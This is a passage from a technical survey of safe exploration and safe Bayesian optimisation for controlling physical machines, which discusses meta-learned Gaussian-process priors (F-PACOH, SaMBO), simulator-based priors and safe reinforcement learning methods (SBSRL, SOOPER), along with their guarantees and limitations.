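Neural-Fly, which O'Connell, Shi and colleagues published in 2022, divides the work the same way on a real drone. From only 12 minutes of flight data, a neural network learns features of the aerodynamic forces, and these features are common to all wind conditions. In flight, the controller updates a small set of coefficients that combine the features. In a wind tunnel with winds of up to 12.1 m/s, the drone followed its path with substantially smaller errors than it did with established nonlinear and adaptive controllers.

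The stability proof for Neural-Fly shows that the tracking error shrinks exponentially until it is within some distance of zero. That distance depends on how well the features fit the true forces, on the measurement noise and on how fast the wind changes. With reliable bounds on all three, a designer could work out how far to keep the drone from a wall once the initial error has died down. The proof does not supply these bounds, and the controller does not plan around obstacles or act more cautiously when its estimates are uncertain. Neural-Fly did not test safe exploration, but it is good evidence that a few coefficients can describe the effect of wind on a real aircraft, which supports the first of the two training assumptions.

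### Guaranteed exploration and learning without related systems

Lew and colleagues assume, without proof, that exploration will eventually make the goal reachable. In their experiments, it did so whenever the task was possible. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) addresses this more directly by requiring each exploratory policy to visit a state where the remaining uncertainty exceeds a chosen tolerance. The policy must also stay safe and end in a safe set under every model consistent with the data. Exploration stops when no such policy exists, because the remaining uncertainty is then within the tolerance everywhere the learner can safely go.

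*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) presents a learner that uses neither related systems nor a prior model of the dynamics. It starts from at least one control known to be safe and one that returns the system to a state from which it can start again. It then expands its safe set much as SafeOpt does, using intervals on the probability of staying safe. The designer has to know that the dynamics are smooth and supply upper limits on the norms of the unknown safety and reset functions. If these limits are uncertain, Brogat-Motte and colleagues recommend overestimating them, which keeps the system safe but slows exploration. They tested the method on a two-dimensional system.

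## Kernels and priors meta-learned for safe controller tuning

Data from related tasks can also help a learner that has no model of how the machine moves. To tune a controller, SafeOpt only needs to predict how the score and the safety measurement depend on a few gains. An engineer who has tuned the same machine before, for other loads or movements, can use the recorded scores and safety measurements to set the prior for the next tuning.

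Without such records, the engineer has to pick the kernel's lengthscale and variance (the square of the amplitude) by hand. If the lengthscale is too long or the variance too small, the intervals are too narrow, and the algorithm may approve a setting that damages the machine. With the opposite error, the algorithm stays safe but needs many trials to make progress. Comparing kernels on the machine is risky because the first sign of a bad kernel may be a trial that breaks the limit.

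### A learned prior that falls back to a plain GP

Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, present F-PACOH, an algorithm that learns a complete GP prior from past tasks. One neural network gives the prior mean m_θ(x), where x lists the controller settings and θ the network weights. A second network Φ_θ goes inside a squared exponential kernel:

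k_θ(x, x′) = ν exp(−‖Φ_θ(x) − Φ_θ(x′)‖² / 2l²)

The second network stretches and compresses the space of settings before the kernel measures distances in it. The one-state controller's cost was steep at small gains and nearly flat around the best gain, so the network can learn from past tasks to move small gains further apart and gains near the best one closer together.

Networks this flexible can easily overfit when there are only ten or twenty past tasks. F-PACOH therefore chooses θ to minimise

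(1/n) Σᵢ [ −(1/Tᵢ) ln p(Dᵢ | θ) + (1/√n + 1/(nTᵢ)) E_X KL(p_θ(h_X) ‖ p₀(h_X)) ]

Here n is the number of past tasks, and Dᵢ contains the Tᵢ measurements from task i. The first term rewards a prior that gives high probability to the measurements of each task taken together. The second penalizes differences from p₀, a GP with mean zero and a squared exponential kernel. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the values h_X that the two priors predict at a set X of settings. The algorithm draws a new X at every step, half from the task's own data and half at random from the whole range of settings.

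At a single setting where the plain GP has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learned prior has mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is

½(s² + m² − 1) − ln s

The penalty is zero only when the two priors agree. With m = 0, it is 1.8 for a learned prior that is ten times too narrow and 2.9 for one that is three times too wide, so it is not especially hard on overconfidence. It helps in regions without past data, where narrow intervals don't improve the first term, so even a weak penalty pulls the prior back to the plain GP. In safe tuning, the unsafe settings are such a region, since careful past runs never tried them.

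The penalty's weight depends mostly on the number of tasks. With 20 tasks of 400 measurements each, it is 0.224. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the weight, but quadrupling the measurements per task would hardly change it, because more measurements on one task add little information about how much tasks differ.

An earlier version of the algorithm, PACOH, penalised large network weights instead. A small weight does not correspond to any particular prediction, so the penalty gave no control over the uncertainty intervals where data were missing. In a one-dimensional test with ten past tasks of ten measurements each, PACOH's 95% intervals were narrow even far from the data, and most of the true function lay outside them. A plain GP's intervals were too wide. F-PACOH's intervals contained about the right share of the true values at every confidence level. Rothfuss and colleagues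 tested the resulting priors on optimisation problems without safety limits, such as choosing settings for machine learning software. They do not expect the random sampling of settings to work well above about 50 dimensions.

### Scoring a kernel on past tasks

In F-PACOH, the designer chooses the lengthscale and variance of the plain GP. If the plain GP is overconfident, the learned prior probably will be too, and the penalty will pull it in that direction. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, choose the lengthscale and variance from past data. Their method, SaMBO (Safe Meta-Bayesian Optimization), scores every candidate kernel separately for calibration and sharpness.

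To compute the calibration score, SaMBO fits a GP to the first t measurements of a past task and predicts the rest, with confidence intervals at 20 levels between 80% and 100%. A level passes if its intervals contain at least that share of the remaining measurements, and the score is the fraction of levels that pass. SaMBO averages the score over every t and every task, then repeats the calculation with each data set in reverse order.

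For the safety constraint, the average has to equal 1, so no level may fail for any task at any t. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because when only one measurement remains, it is either inside the interval or outside, so it has to lie inside even the 80% interval. A GP whose 80% intervals contained exactly 80% of all measurements would fail this test on about four of 20 tasks. The search therefore tends to pick kernels with wider intervals than calibration alone would require. For the objective, where an error only wastes trials, an average of 0.95 is enough.

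A GP with very wide intervals would pass every calibration test but be useless, because it would never certify anything new. SaMBO therefore also computes a sharpness score, the average standard deviation of the same predictions, and looks for the kernel with the lowest score among those that pass the calibration test.

### Searching with a frontier

Testing one kernel on 20 tasks of 400 measurements takes about 16,000 GP fits, counting both orders, so SaMBO should test as few kernels as possible. It relies on the fact that a larger variance or a shorter lengthscale widens the intervals, which improves calibration but worsens sharpness.

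Suppose a kernel with variance 2 and lengthscale 0.4 passes. Every kernel with a larger variance and a shorter lengthscale will also pass but be less sharp, so the search can discard them. If a kernel with variance 2 and lengthscale 1 then fails, every kernel with a smaller variance and a longer lengthscale will also fail. Rothfuss and colleagues search variances from 1 to 6 and lengthscales from 0.01 to 5 on a logarithmic scale, where these two tests would rule out nearly half of the area. The remaining candidates lie between two staircase-shaped frontiers, one through the kernels that passed and one through those that failed. The search next tests the kernel that would narrow this gap most if the less helpful of the two outcomes occurred.

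The team proves that at most 81 tests are needed to bring the result within a sixteenth of the largest possible error, compared with 289 on a regular grid. In practice, 20 tests came very close to the best kernel. Those 20 tests took about a minute and a half on 16 processor cores with the 8,000 measurements above, and training the F-PACOH networks took another four minutes.

The search relies on a longer lengthscale shrinking the standard deviation and worsening calibration. The standard deviation always shrinks, but calibration gets worse only if the kernel variance is at least as large as the variance of the data. With a smaller kernel variance, the GP is overconfident far from its measurements, and a longer lengthscale can improve calibration by extending the measurements' influence. Rothfuss and colleagues avoid this case by rescaling the data and searching only kernel variances of 1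 or more.

After the search, SaMBO trains one F-PACOH prior for the objective and another for the safety constraint, and passes both to a safe optimiser, either SafeOpt or GoOSE, a related algorithm that enlarges the safe set only towards settings that look promising. SaMBO runs the calibration test on the plain GP, not on the trained networks, and relies on the penalty to keep the networks close to that GP wherever data are missing.

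### Tuning a machine for wafer inspection

The team tested SaMBO on two families of two-input synthetic functions and on a linear axis, a motorised stage from a machine that inspects semiconductor wafers. The axis has a position controller and a velocity controller, with three gains in total. The goal was a small position error after each movement, and the constraint limited vibration, measured as the largest peak in the frequency spectrum of the velocity signal. Each task was a different step size, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres, because the axis responds differently to the same gains at different scales.

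| Test | Past tasks | Measurements per task | Past measurements | Trials in a new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelback functions | 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Eggholder functions | 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 200 |
| Linear axis, simulated | 20 | 400 | 8,000 | about 200 |
| Linear axis, real | 20 | 400 | 8,000 | about 40 |

In all four tests, SaMBO found good settings in fewer trials than SafeOpt and GoOSE did without a learned prior. No method broke the safety constraint. The absence of violations is especially encouraging for the vibration limit, because a squared exponential kernel assumes smooth functions, but a spectral peak can jump when a gain changes slightly.

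SafeOpt and GoOSE also used the kernels that the frontier search had chosen from the past data, so the comparison isolates the benefit of the neural networks, which is faster tuning. It cannot show that the networks made tuning safer, because the plain GPs were safe too. Rothfuss and colleagues tested the search separately by running GoOSE for 200 trials with each kernel on a grid. Every kernel that passed the calibration test led to runs without a violation.

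They evaluated each method on at least four new tasks with five random seeds each. If these are 20 independent runs, zero violations rule out only failure rates above 14% per run, at 95% confidence. But the five runs on each task share the same true functions, so they may well succeed or fail together. If we count only the four distinct tasks, the limit is 53%. Pooling the four tests would lower both figures, but this assumes that a synthetic function and a real axis have the same failure rate.

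The new tasks were also similar to the old ones. The machine and the controller stayed the same, so tasks differed only in step size. If the 20 past tasks were spread evenly over the range on a log scale, there were about seven for every factor of ten, and any new step size was close to a past one. The same number of tasks would cover a family of machines much more thinly if load, temperature and wear all varied at once.

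### Eight thousand measurements before the first trial

Each new run on the real axis took about 40 trials, after 8,000 measurements on past tasks. Even if a learned prior saved all 40 trials every time, it would take 200 new tasks to save as many trials as the measurements needed to learn it.

Whether this matters depends on where the past data come from. Rothfuss and colleagues consider a machine whose owner has already tuned it many times, so collecting the data requires no extra experiments. In their own experiments, they generated the data by running SafeOpt on each past task. They do not say whether the runs that supplied data for the hardware test took place on the machine or in their simulator, a detailed model fitted to measurements of the real axis. If they used the simulator, the hardware result also depends on how closely it matches the machine.

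A movement in the simulation lasts 1.2 seconds. If movements on the machine are as short, 8,000 of them take less than three hours, not counting pauses and computation. The same number of five-second drone flights, like those of Berkenkamp and colleagues, would take 11 hours, and no patient with a spinal implant could try 8,000 settings.

The past runs also had to be safe, but they could not use a kernel learned from earlier runs. The team therefore chose a conservative lengthscale by hand for each family of tasks (0.4, after rescaling, for the vibration constraint on the axis) and supplied a starting point known to be safe. With SaMBO, an engineer still has to choose a safe kernel, but for the earlier tasks instead of the new one. A cautious choice requires more trials on those earlier tasks, but the engineer has to make it only once.

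Less data may be enough. On the Camelback functions, F-PACOH with 1,000 past measurements found much better final settings than a plain GP, and doubling the number of tasks helped more than doubling the measurements per task. However, that comparison measured the quality of the settings, and a calibration test becomes less reliable with fewer tasks. F-PACOH can also build its prior as it goes. In one test without safety limits, it started with no past data and optimised ten related functions in succession, with 20 trials each. Of the meta-learning methods compared, only F-PACOH improved significantly as data accumulated.

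Tuning more gains would need more data. Four hundred points spread evenly over three gains give about seven values per gain, but over ten gains they give fewer than two. Most settings then have no past data nearby, so the learned prior falls back to the plain GP almost everywhere and loses its advantage. Rothfuss and colleagues say they know of no successful application of safe Bayesian optimisation to a high-dimensional problem with a safety constraint.

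### Learning the prior with a guarantee

SaMBO has a proof of how fast its search narrows down the kernel, but no proof that the resulting trials are safe. Proofs about learned priors need stronger assumptions about how the tasks are related.

Wang, Kim and Kaelbling (2018), in *Regret bounds for meta Bayesian optimization with an unknown Gaussian process prior*, assume that the past functions and the new one are independent draws from one GP whose mean and kernel nobody knows. In the simplest version there is a fixed list of settings, and all N past functions have a measurement at every setting on the list. The average result at a setting then estimates the prior mean there, and the sample covariance between two settings estimates the kernel. No lengthscale is involved, and the function need not be smooth. After t trials on the new function, at settings X with results y, the predictions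 are

μ̂_t(x) = μ̂(x) + k̂(x, X) k̂(X, X)⁻¹ (y − μ̂(X))

k̂_t(x) = (N − 1)/(N − t − 1) · (k̂(x, x) − k̂(x, X) k̂(X, X)⁻¹ k̂(X, x))

These are the usual GP formulas with estimates in place of the true mean and kernel, except for the factor in front of the variance. An estimated covariance fits chance variation in the past data as well as the real pattern, so the uncorrected formula underestimates the uncertainty about the new function. With N = 62 and t = 39, the uncorrected variance averages 36% of the correct value. With 20 past functions, the factor becomes infinite after 19 trials.

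The main theorem requires at least 4 ln(6/δ) + T + 2 past functions for T new trials. For 40 trials and δ = 0.05, that is 62 functions, three times as many tasks as SaMBO used for the linear axis. The theorem limits how far the best trial falls short of the true optimum. It allows the algorithm to try any setting, so it does not prevent it from trying a bad one.

A supporting result does bound the error in the predictions. With δ = 0.05 and 62 past functions, the estimated mean at a given setting after 39 trials lies within 2.9 standard deviations of the mean that the true prior would give. With 1,000 past functions, it lies within 0.3. But this bound holds for each setting separately, whereas a safe optimiser needs one that holds for all settings at once. If a designer split δ evenly over the 40,000 settings SaMBO chose among and over 40 rounds, they would need over 100 million past functions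 to bring the error within one standard deviation. A sharper proof would probably need far fewer.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on robot planning problems, such as choosing one of 162 ways to grasp an object among obstacles. They had data from 1,800 past problems, or about 290,000 evaluations in planning software, where an impossible grasp results only in a low score. The method did poorly with 1% of the data, but with more it clearly beat a GP with a standard kernel. For a continuous range of settings, the theory assumes the designer already knows a set of features whose weights vary from task to task. ALPaCA uses the same model but also has to learn the features.

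A guarantee closer to what SafeOpt needs comes from Kassraie, Rothfuss and Krause (2022), in *Meta-Learning Hypothesis Spaces for Sequential Decision-making*. Their algorithm, Meta-KeL, starts from a list of known base kernels and assumes that the true kernel is a weighted sum of a few of them:

k(x, x′) = Σⱼ ηⱼ kⱼ(x, x′), with most ηⱼ equal to zero

The method uses past data to identify which base kernels belong in the sum. With high probability, the resulting interval holds for every input and every round at once. Each function only has to lie in the function space of the true kernel and have a norm of at most B, and does not have to be a random draw.

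The proof can fail if the algorithm leaves out a base kernel that the new task needs. Suppose the pendulum example has one base kernel for each of the features sin θ, ω and u. If the past data came from almost frictionless pendulums, the algorithm might drop the kernel for ω. If the next pendulum had a rusty bearing, the intervals would then shrink around the wrong function, as they did for the designer who forgot about friction. Kassraie and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every base kernel in the true sum contributes at least a minimum amount to the past functions, and that the past inputs varied enough to tell the base kernels apart. Cautious tuning runs may not satisfy the second condition because they stay near their starting point.

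The designer also has to supply B and a list of base kernels that contains the right ones. Under these conditions, Meta-KeL comes with a proof, which F-PACOH and similar methods lack, as Kassraie and colleagues point out. But it is less flexible than neural networks, which can learn a kernel that isn't on a predefined list.

### Why past calibration is not enough

SaMBO's test checks whether a kernel's intervals worked on 20 past tasks, but only at the settings that past runs recorded, all of which were safe. Safety on the next task depends on how the optimiser judges settings just outside the safe set, some of which are unsafe. The test gives little evidence about the intervals there.

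The optimiser can also encounter errors much more often than 5% of the time, even if its 95% intervals are exactly calibrated. Over 40,000 settings, about 2,000 true values would lie outside such intervals, and at some of these settings the model is too optimistic. Because the optimiser searches for high scores and tries to push the boundary outwards, it tends to choose settings where the model is optimistic, whether rightly or wrongly. The interval of Chowdhury and Gopalan avoids this problem because, with high probability, it holds at every setting at once.

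A kernel that passes on past tasks may still fail on the next one. Twenty tasks without a failure would rule out only a failure rate above 14% among new tasks, at 95% confidence, and even this is too optimistic because the search picked the kernel for passing on those 20. Rothfuss and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsafe if there are too few past data or if the new task differs systematically from the old ones. Lew and colleagues' guarantee for ALPaCA covers all states and inputs together, but it depends on a calibration assumption that would have taken about 360 random payloads to check.

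Some newer methods aim for a guarantee that depends less on the prior. *Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification* (2024) proposes Trust-Bayes, a training method that directly targets reliable intervals, and compares its predictions with those of an ordinary meta-learned prior on ten random functions. Zhang, in *On Bayesian Methods for Black Box Optimization*, corrects the safe set during the new task with online conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals according to how often they have been wrong so far. Users can set the rate of violations as low as they like, but not to zero. At a rate of 5%, a run of 40 trials may contain two violations, which is acceptable if a violation means a rejected part but not if it means a crashed drone.

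An engineer without past tasks can make a structural assumption instead. Wang (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, tunes several linked controllers at once and argues that hardware trials are too expensive to run by the hundreds or thousands. The kernel assumes that the score is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few gains. In the simplest case, where each function depends on one gain, ten gains with ten values each leave 100 function values to learn instead of ten billion. On an electric motor, the method needed fewer trials than other safe optimisers and never broke the hard safety limit. If two gains interact in a way that the sum leaves out, the intervals can be too narrow, and there are no past tasks to reveal the interaction beforehand.

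## Simulators and known safe policies as the starting point

A reinforcement learner improves its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, by running it for many episodes and favouring behaviour that earns more reward. A robot's policy is often a neural network with thousands of weights, far more parameters than SafeOpt can tune. Engineers therefore usually train it in a simulator or on recorded data before it controls the real machine. In safe exploration, this training also supplies some of the knowledge the designer would otherwise have to provide.

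| Starting point | What it supplies | What the designer still has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | the prior mean μ, and a place to train a first policy | a limit on the gap between simulator and machine |
| Recordings of the real machine | a learned μ, with narrower intervals near the data | the safety of the recorded runs, and the intervals away from the data |
| Policy known to be safe | the safe seed | a model that shows when to return to that policy |

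None of these starting points supplies the norm bound B, and a GP still needs a kernel.

### A simulator as the prior mean

In the framework of Vignola and colleagues, μ can come from a simulator or from recordings, and B then limits the gap between μ and the real dynamics. Their algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), works in episodes of T steps. Every step has a cost, such as the energy lost in a collision, and a policy π counts as safe if

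J_c(π, f) ≤ d

Here J_c is π's expected total cost per episode under dynamics f, and d is now a budget that the designer sets.

The learner doesn't know f, so ideally it would check a policy against every function within the GP's intervals. That is intractable in general. SBSRL instead draws M complete models of the dynamics from the GP prior before the first episode. Each one is the simulator plus a different random error, so one sampled car might grip the road better than the simulated car and another might grip it worse. Every episode then has three steps:

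- The algorithm clips each sampled model to the current GP intervals, which moves the samples closer to the data.
- It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that stays within a slightly reduced budget, d − Δ_ζ, in all M models. The policy also has to pass through states that are uncertain enough to be worth measuring.
- It runs the policy on the machine and updates the GP.

Learning stops when no policy meets both conditions, because the model then predicts every policy it considers safe accurately enough.

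The safety proof needs at least one sampled model to lie within a distance ζ of the true dynamics at every state and action. The learner doesn't have to know which one, since the policy stays within the reduced budget in all of them. The expected cost on the real machine can then differ from the cost in the close model by at most

Δ_ζ = ζ √n_x T² C_max / σ_w

where n_x is the number of state variables, C_max the highest possible cost of a step and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise. This is exactly the amount by which the algorithm reduced the budget. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy it runs is therefore within the full budget.

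### Thirty samples instead of billions

The theorem also gives the number of samples that makes a close model likely enough:

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

The quantity exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a function drawn from the GP with its mean set to zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere.

In an invented example, a machine has two states, episodes of 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and noise of 0.1. The kernel has amplitude 1, B is 1 and δ is 0.05. The safe seed is a policy that stays 10 below the budget under every plausible model. Δ_ζ must be smaller than this margin, so ζ must be below 0.00007. Even at a single input, a random function has only a 0.00006 probability of coming that close to zero, so M must be at least 2.6 billion.

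A better simulator lowers this number by reducing B, which appears squared in the exponent. With two states, halving B from 4 to 2 divides the required samples by about 160,000. Adding states also raises the number quickly. In the example, a third state would multiply it by about 29,000, even if ζ stayed the same.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their GP experiments. They describe the bound as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. In the invented example, the chance that any of 30 samples comes as close as the proof requires is below one in ten million, so if a learner with so few samples stays safe, it must be for another reason. Probably the samples err in different directions, and a policy that is safe in all 30 is usually also safe for dynamics that lie between them.

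### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

The GP experiments used two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The pendulum's cost was its angular speed, with a budget of 6, and the cart's cost was its distance from the centre, with a budget of 1.5. The pendulum learner started without data, while the cart-pole learner had an offline data set. Over five random seeds, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and reached nearly optimal reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the GP's mean prediction exceeded the budget in both tasks. Both versions had the same prior, so the difference came from checking the policy against several models.

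These experiments follow the theory more closely than the larger ones do, but they don't meet all its conditions. The planner used only 30 samples and penalised constraint violations instead of ruling them out. In the main runs, it also drew the model's error afresh at every simulated step, which is faster but not covered by the theorem. A separate test included the proof's sampling scheme, which keeps each model fixed throughout learning except for the clipping, and this scheme also produced no violations. Redrawing the models after every episode led to small violations on the cart-pole, where the worst overshoot averaged 0.025 across seeds, or under 2% of the budget.

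The computing time of a GP grows with the cube of the number of data points, so for larger tasks Vignola and colleagues replaced the GP with an ensemble of five neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They tested this version on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a four-legged robot. For each task they trained five priors on the same offline data and ran five seeds from each, giving 25 runs per task. The learner stayed within the budget throughout. MBPO, a standard algorithm that does not account for uncertainty, exceeded it in some tasks.

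Vignola and colleagues call the ensemble version an empirical heuristic that the GP theorems do not cover. There is no guarantee that at least one of the five networks is close to the true dynamics. The policy that collected the offline data could also be unsafe, so the safety results for these tasks cover only the period after the first data set was collected.

In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. The car has seven states and two inputs, and the controller runs at 60 Hz. Because commands and measurements arrive late, the networks received a window of past states and inputs containing 45 numbers. The team first recorded 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but suboptimal policy. SBSRL then learned on the real car for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. It earned more reward than the initial policy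 and kept the average cost within the budget. A version that relied on the ensemble's average prediction had higher costs.

### Handing control back to a safe policy

SBSRL decides before an episode whether a policy is safe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, check every action during the episode. Their algorithm, SOOPER, has two policies: the one it is learning and a cautious prior policy from a simulator or offline data. At step t, it accepts the learner's action a_t in state s_t only if

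c_<t + γᵗ Q(s_t, a_t) < d

The term c_<t is the cost so far. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. If the inequality fails, the agent switches to the prior policy, and in the proof it follows that policy until the episode ends.

Suppose the budget is 25 and a robot has incurred a cost of 10, ignoring the discount. The learner proposes an action, and the estimated cost of taking it and then following the prior policy is 12. The total of 22 is within the budget, so the robot takes the action. In the next state, the learner's proposal would bring the total to 28, so the prior policy takes over. The expected total is still at most 22, because the previous check already included the cost of switching to the prior policy at this point.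 After each accepted action, the robot can therefore switch to the prior policy at the next step and keep the expected total within the budget. At the first step, it can run the prior policy from the start, which is assumed to be within the budget.

To compute Q, the algorithm follows the prior policy in the mean model and adds λ‖σ_n(s, a)‖ to the cost of every step. This extra charge covers the worst model within the intervals, so the algorithm never has to search for it. The theorem sets

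λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n_x) β / σ_w

where C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the bound on the kernel, and β is the multiplier on the GP's standard deviation. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, seven states, β = 6 and noise of 0.1, λ is about 22,000. A model uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would then add 22 to the estimated cost, nearly the whole budget in the example. The experiments use neural ensembles, for which the theory gives no value of β, and Wendl and colleagues study the effect of λ by varying it directly. On the cart-pole, larger values made the learner satisfy the constraint more consistently, while smaller ones gave higher rewards.

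### What the prior policy has to guarantee

Wendl and colleagues assume that the prior policy stays within the budget for every dynamics function in an initial set. With a simulator, this set contains every function within a known distance of the simulator's predictions. They also assume that, from every state, the prior policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy that respects the budget. An engineer can test whether the prior policy stays within the budget by running it many times from its usual starting states. These runs provide little evidence about the second assumption, because it also covers states that only the new policy would visit.

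An algorithm with a safe prior policy still needs a model, because it must predict what that policy would do after an unfamiliar action. The proof therefore also requires calibrated intervals, a known B, and known limits on how quickly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change.

SOOPER trains the new policy in its learned model. A simulated episode ends when the safety check would hand control to the prior policy, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still have earned. The learner therefore benefits from avoiding the handover only when it has a better safe option. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states. In an ablation on the cart-pole and a simulated race car, costs fell and the prior policy took over less often when episodes ended early, but costs stayed high when they did not.

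### Experiments with and without the prior policy

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policies under one set of dynamics and continued the learning under another. SOOPER was the only algorithm to stay within the budget in all five, although the others all started from the same prior policy. In another task, the learner balanced a pole using three stacked camera images of 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 pixel values. An image encoder, trained beforehand under slightly different dynamics, compressed these into a smaller set of features for the learner to model.

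The clearest test of the prior policy was a navigation task that halved the size of the goal from 0.3 to 0.15. Two learners started from a policy trained to reach the larger goal. One could also fall back on that policy, and the other on a hand-written rule that braked the robot. Both satisfied the constraint, but the one with the braking rule learned more slowly. Learners whose new policy started from scratch did not solve the task within 200 episodes, with either fallback. The braking rule was therefore enough for safety in this test, and the old policy mainly helped by guiding the learner roughly toward the goal.

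The team also trained three prior policies with different degrees of caution for another navigation task. SOOPER stayed safe and reached about the same final reward with all three. All three policies were already safe at the outset, so this result does not show how SOOPER performs with an unsafe one. SOOPER also stayed safe when random disturbances changed each action by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the proof assumes Gaussian noise added to the state.

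On the remote-controlled race car, the prior policy was trained in a simulator based on the car's physics. Learning on the real car roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the budget over five seeds. A second experiment used a prior policy trained on recordings from the car and also stayed within the budget. The simulator-trained policy had collected those recordings, so this experiment also relied on the simulator.

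### Training for safety inside the simulator

The simulated prior policies came from *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a method for moving a policy to a real robot without further training. It builds on domain randomisation, in which the simulator's parameters, such as mass or friction, change at random during training. This makes a policy less dependent on any single simulator, but a policy can have a low average cost and still be dangerous in one of them. For example, a policy with costs of 0, 0, 0, 5 and 45 in five simulators meets an average budget of 15 but fails badly in the last one.

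SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever the randomised simulators disagree about the next state, so the policy avoids states where its safety depends on parameters that aren't known precisely. As and colleagues prove that the transfer is safe under their assumptions, and report that the method satisfied the safety constraints in simulated benchmarks and on two different real robots. They compare it with ordinary domain randomisation, which is practical but can lead to unsafe behaviour, and with robust methods that have proofs but are hard to scale.

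SPiDR supplies a safe policy but does not learn on the real machine. Its penalty reflects only differences between the simulators. If all of them leave out the same effect, such as motor delay, they will make the same wrong prediction and the penalty will be zero.

### A simulator prior for a neural network

A simulator can also shape the learned model itself. Neural networks usually start with random weights, so before they see any data their predictions have nothing to do with physics. Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference*, train an ensemble of networks with a prior that adds two random functions:

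h(x) = g(x, φ) + h̃(x)

Here x contains the state and action, and φ is a list of the simulator's parameters, drawn at random from a plausible range (φ no longer denotes a probability exponent). The function g is the simulator's prediction. The second term, h̃, is drawn from a zero-mean GP and represents whatever the simulator cannot reproduce with any choice of parameters. The GP's amplitude sets the assumed size of this gap.

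The method, SIM-FSVGD, needs only the simulator's outputs, not its equations. At each training step, it picks random inputs, runs simulators with different parameters on them, and adds random differences to the outputs to represent the gap between simulation and reality. It approximates the results by a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. It then adjusts the networks to fit both the measurements and this Gaussian, with an extra term that keeps their predictions from all becoming the same.

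For example, suppose a simulator predicts an acceleration of φu for a motor command u, where φ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, and the gap has amplitude 0.1. Before any data, the standard deviation of the prediction at u = 2 is 0.61. One measurement at u = 1, with noise of 0.05, reduces it to 0.23, even if the gaps at the two commands are unrelated, because the accelerations at both commands depend on the same φ. A learned feature in ALPaCA works the same way, but here the simulator provides the relationship, so this approach doesn't need recordings of related machines.

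The team compared SIM-FSVGD with three alternatives:

- the same network training without a simulator;
- fitting the simulator's parameters to the data, with no correction;
- fitting the simulator first and then training networks on the remaining error.

They tested all four on a simulated pendulum, a simulated race car and a real one. The prior for both cars was a simple model without tyre forces, although the real car could drift. The real car's state has six variables, which describe its position, orientation and velocities. Commands took effect about 80 milliseconds late, so the team added the last three two-dimensional commands to the state, giving 12 variables in total.

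The score was the negative log-likelihood on test data, which penalises errors more heavily when the model is confident. With little data, SIM-FSVGD scored better than every alternative by orders of magnitude, but with more data it performed about as well as the other methods that could learn the gap. Leaving out the GP term made the results worse, particularly for the pendulum and the race car, so the simulator alone was not a sufficient prior.

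Rothfuss and colleagues also used the model to teach the real car to park by drifting, using less than half the data the previous best method needed. The experiments measured prediction and learning speed and did not impose a safety constraint. *Learning More With Less* (2025) applies the same prior to robots that move around and handle objects.

### A budget on average is weaker than a limit

SBSRL and SOOPER guarantee a limit on expected cost, while SafeOpt keeps every trial above its threshold with high probability. For the race car, Vignola and colleagues set SBSRL's budget at 15 units of energy lost in collisions, so that the car could lightly touch the tyres. A car that lost 150 units in one run out of ten and nothing in the others would also meet this budget on average.

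A designer can use a limit on expected cost to limit crashes by setting the cost to 1 if an episode contains a crash and 0 otherwise. The expected cost then equals the probability of a crash. A budget of 0.01 allows an average of one crash in 100 episodes. Over the 75 episodes of the race car experiment, the chance of at least one crash would be up to 53%. Keeping that chance below 5% would take a budget of about 0.0007 per episode.

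The designer can't set the budget to zero if costs are never negative, because SBSRL requires a seed policy that stays below the budget by a positive margin. A very small budget also makes the margin small, so a sampled model has to be even closer to the true one, which requires more samples.

The "high probability" in these theorems doesn't guarantee that each episode stays within the budget. In SBSRL, the probability 1 − 2δ concerns whether the learned model and the samples are good enough to keep every policy's expected cost within the budget. Even when they are, noise can make the cost of an individual episode far higher than the average. SOOPER tracks the cost accumulated so far, so it can react to a bad start, but its estimate of the remaining cost is still an average.

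SOOPER's discount factor further weakens the limit for long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts for about 5% of its undiscounted cost. Wendl and colleagues measured undiscounted costs in their experiments, usually averaged over 128 trajectories, so their measure is stricter than the theorem's in not discounting later costs. But the average can be within the budget even when several trajectories exceed it.

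Both papers list limits on individual states as future work. Their methods also assume the machine returns to a starting state after every episode. Someone can carry the race car back to the start, but a drone that has drifted towards a wall may have to recover by itself.

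## How much of the scalability comes from prior knowledge

When a race car starts with a policy from a simulator and then improves within its safety budget, both the initial policy and the later learning contribute to the result. Success on a machine with many state variables therefore does not by itself show that safe exploration works in that many dimensions.

### A fair test

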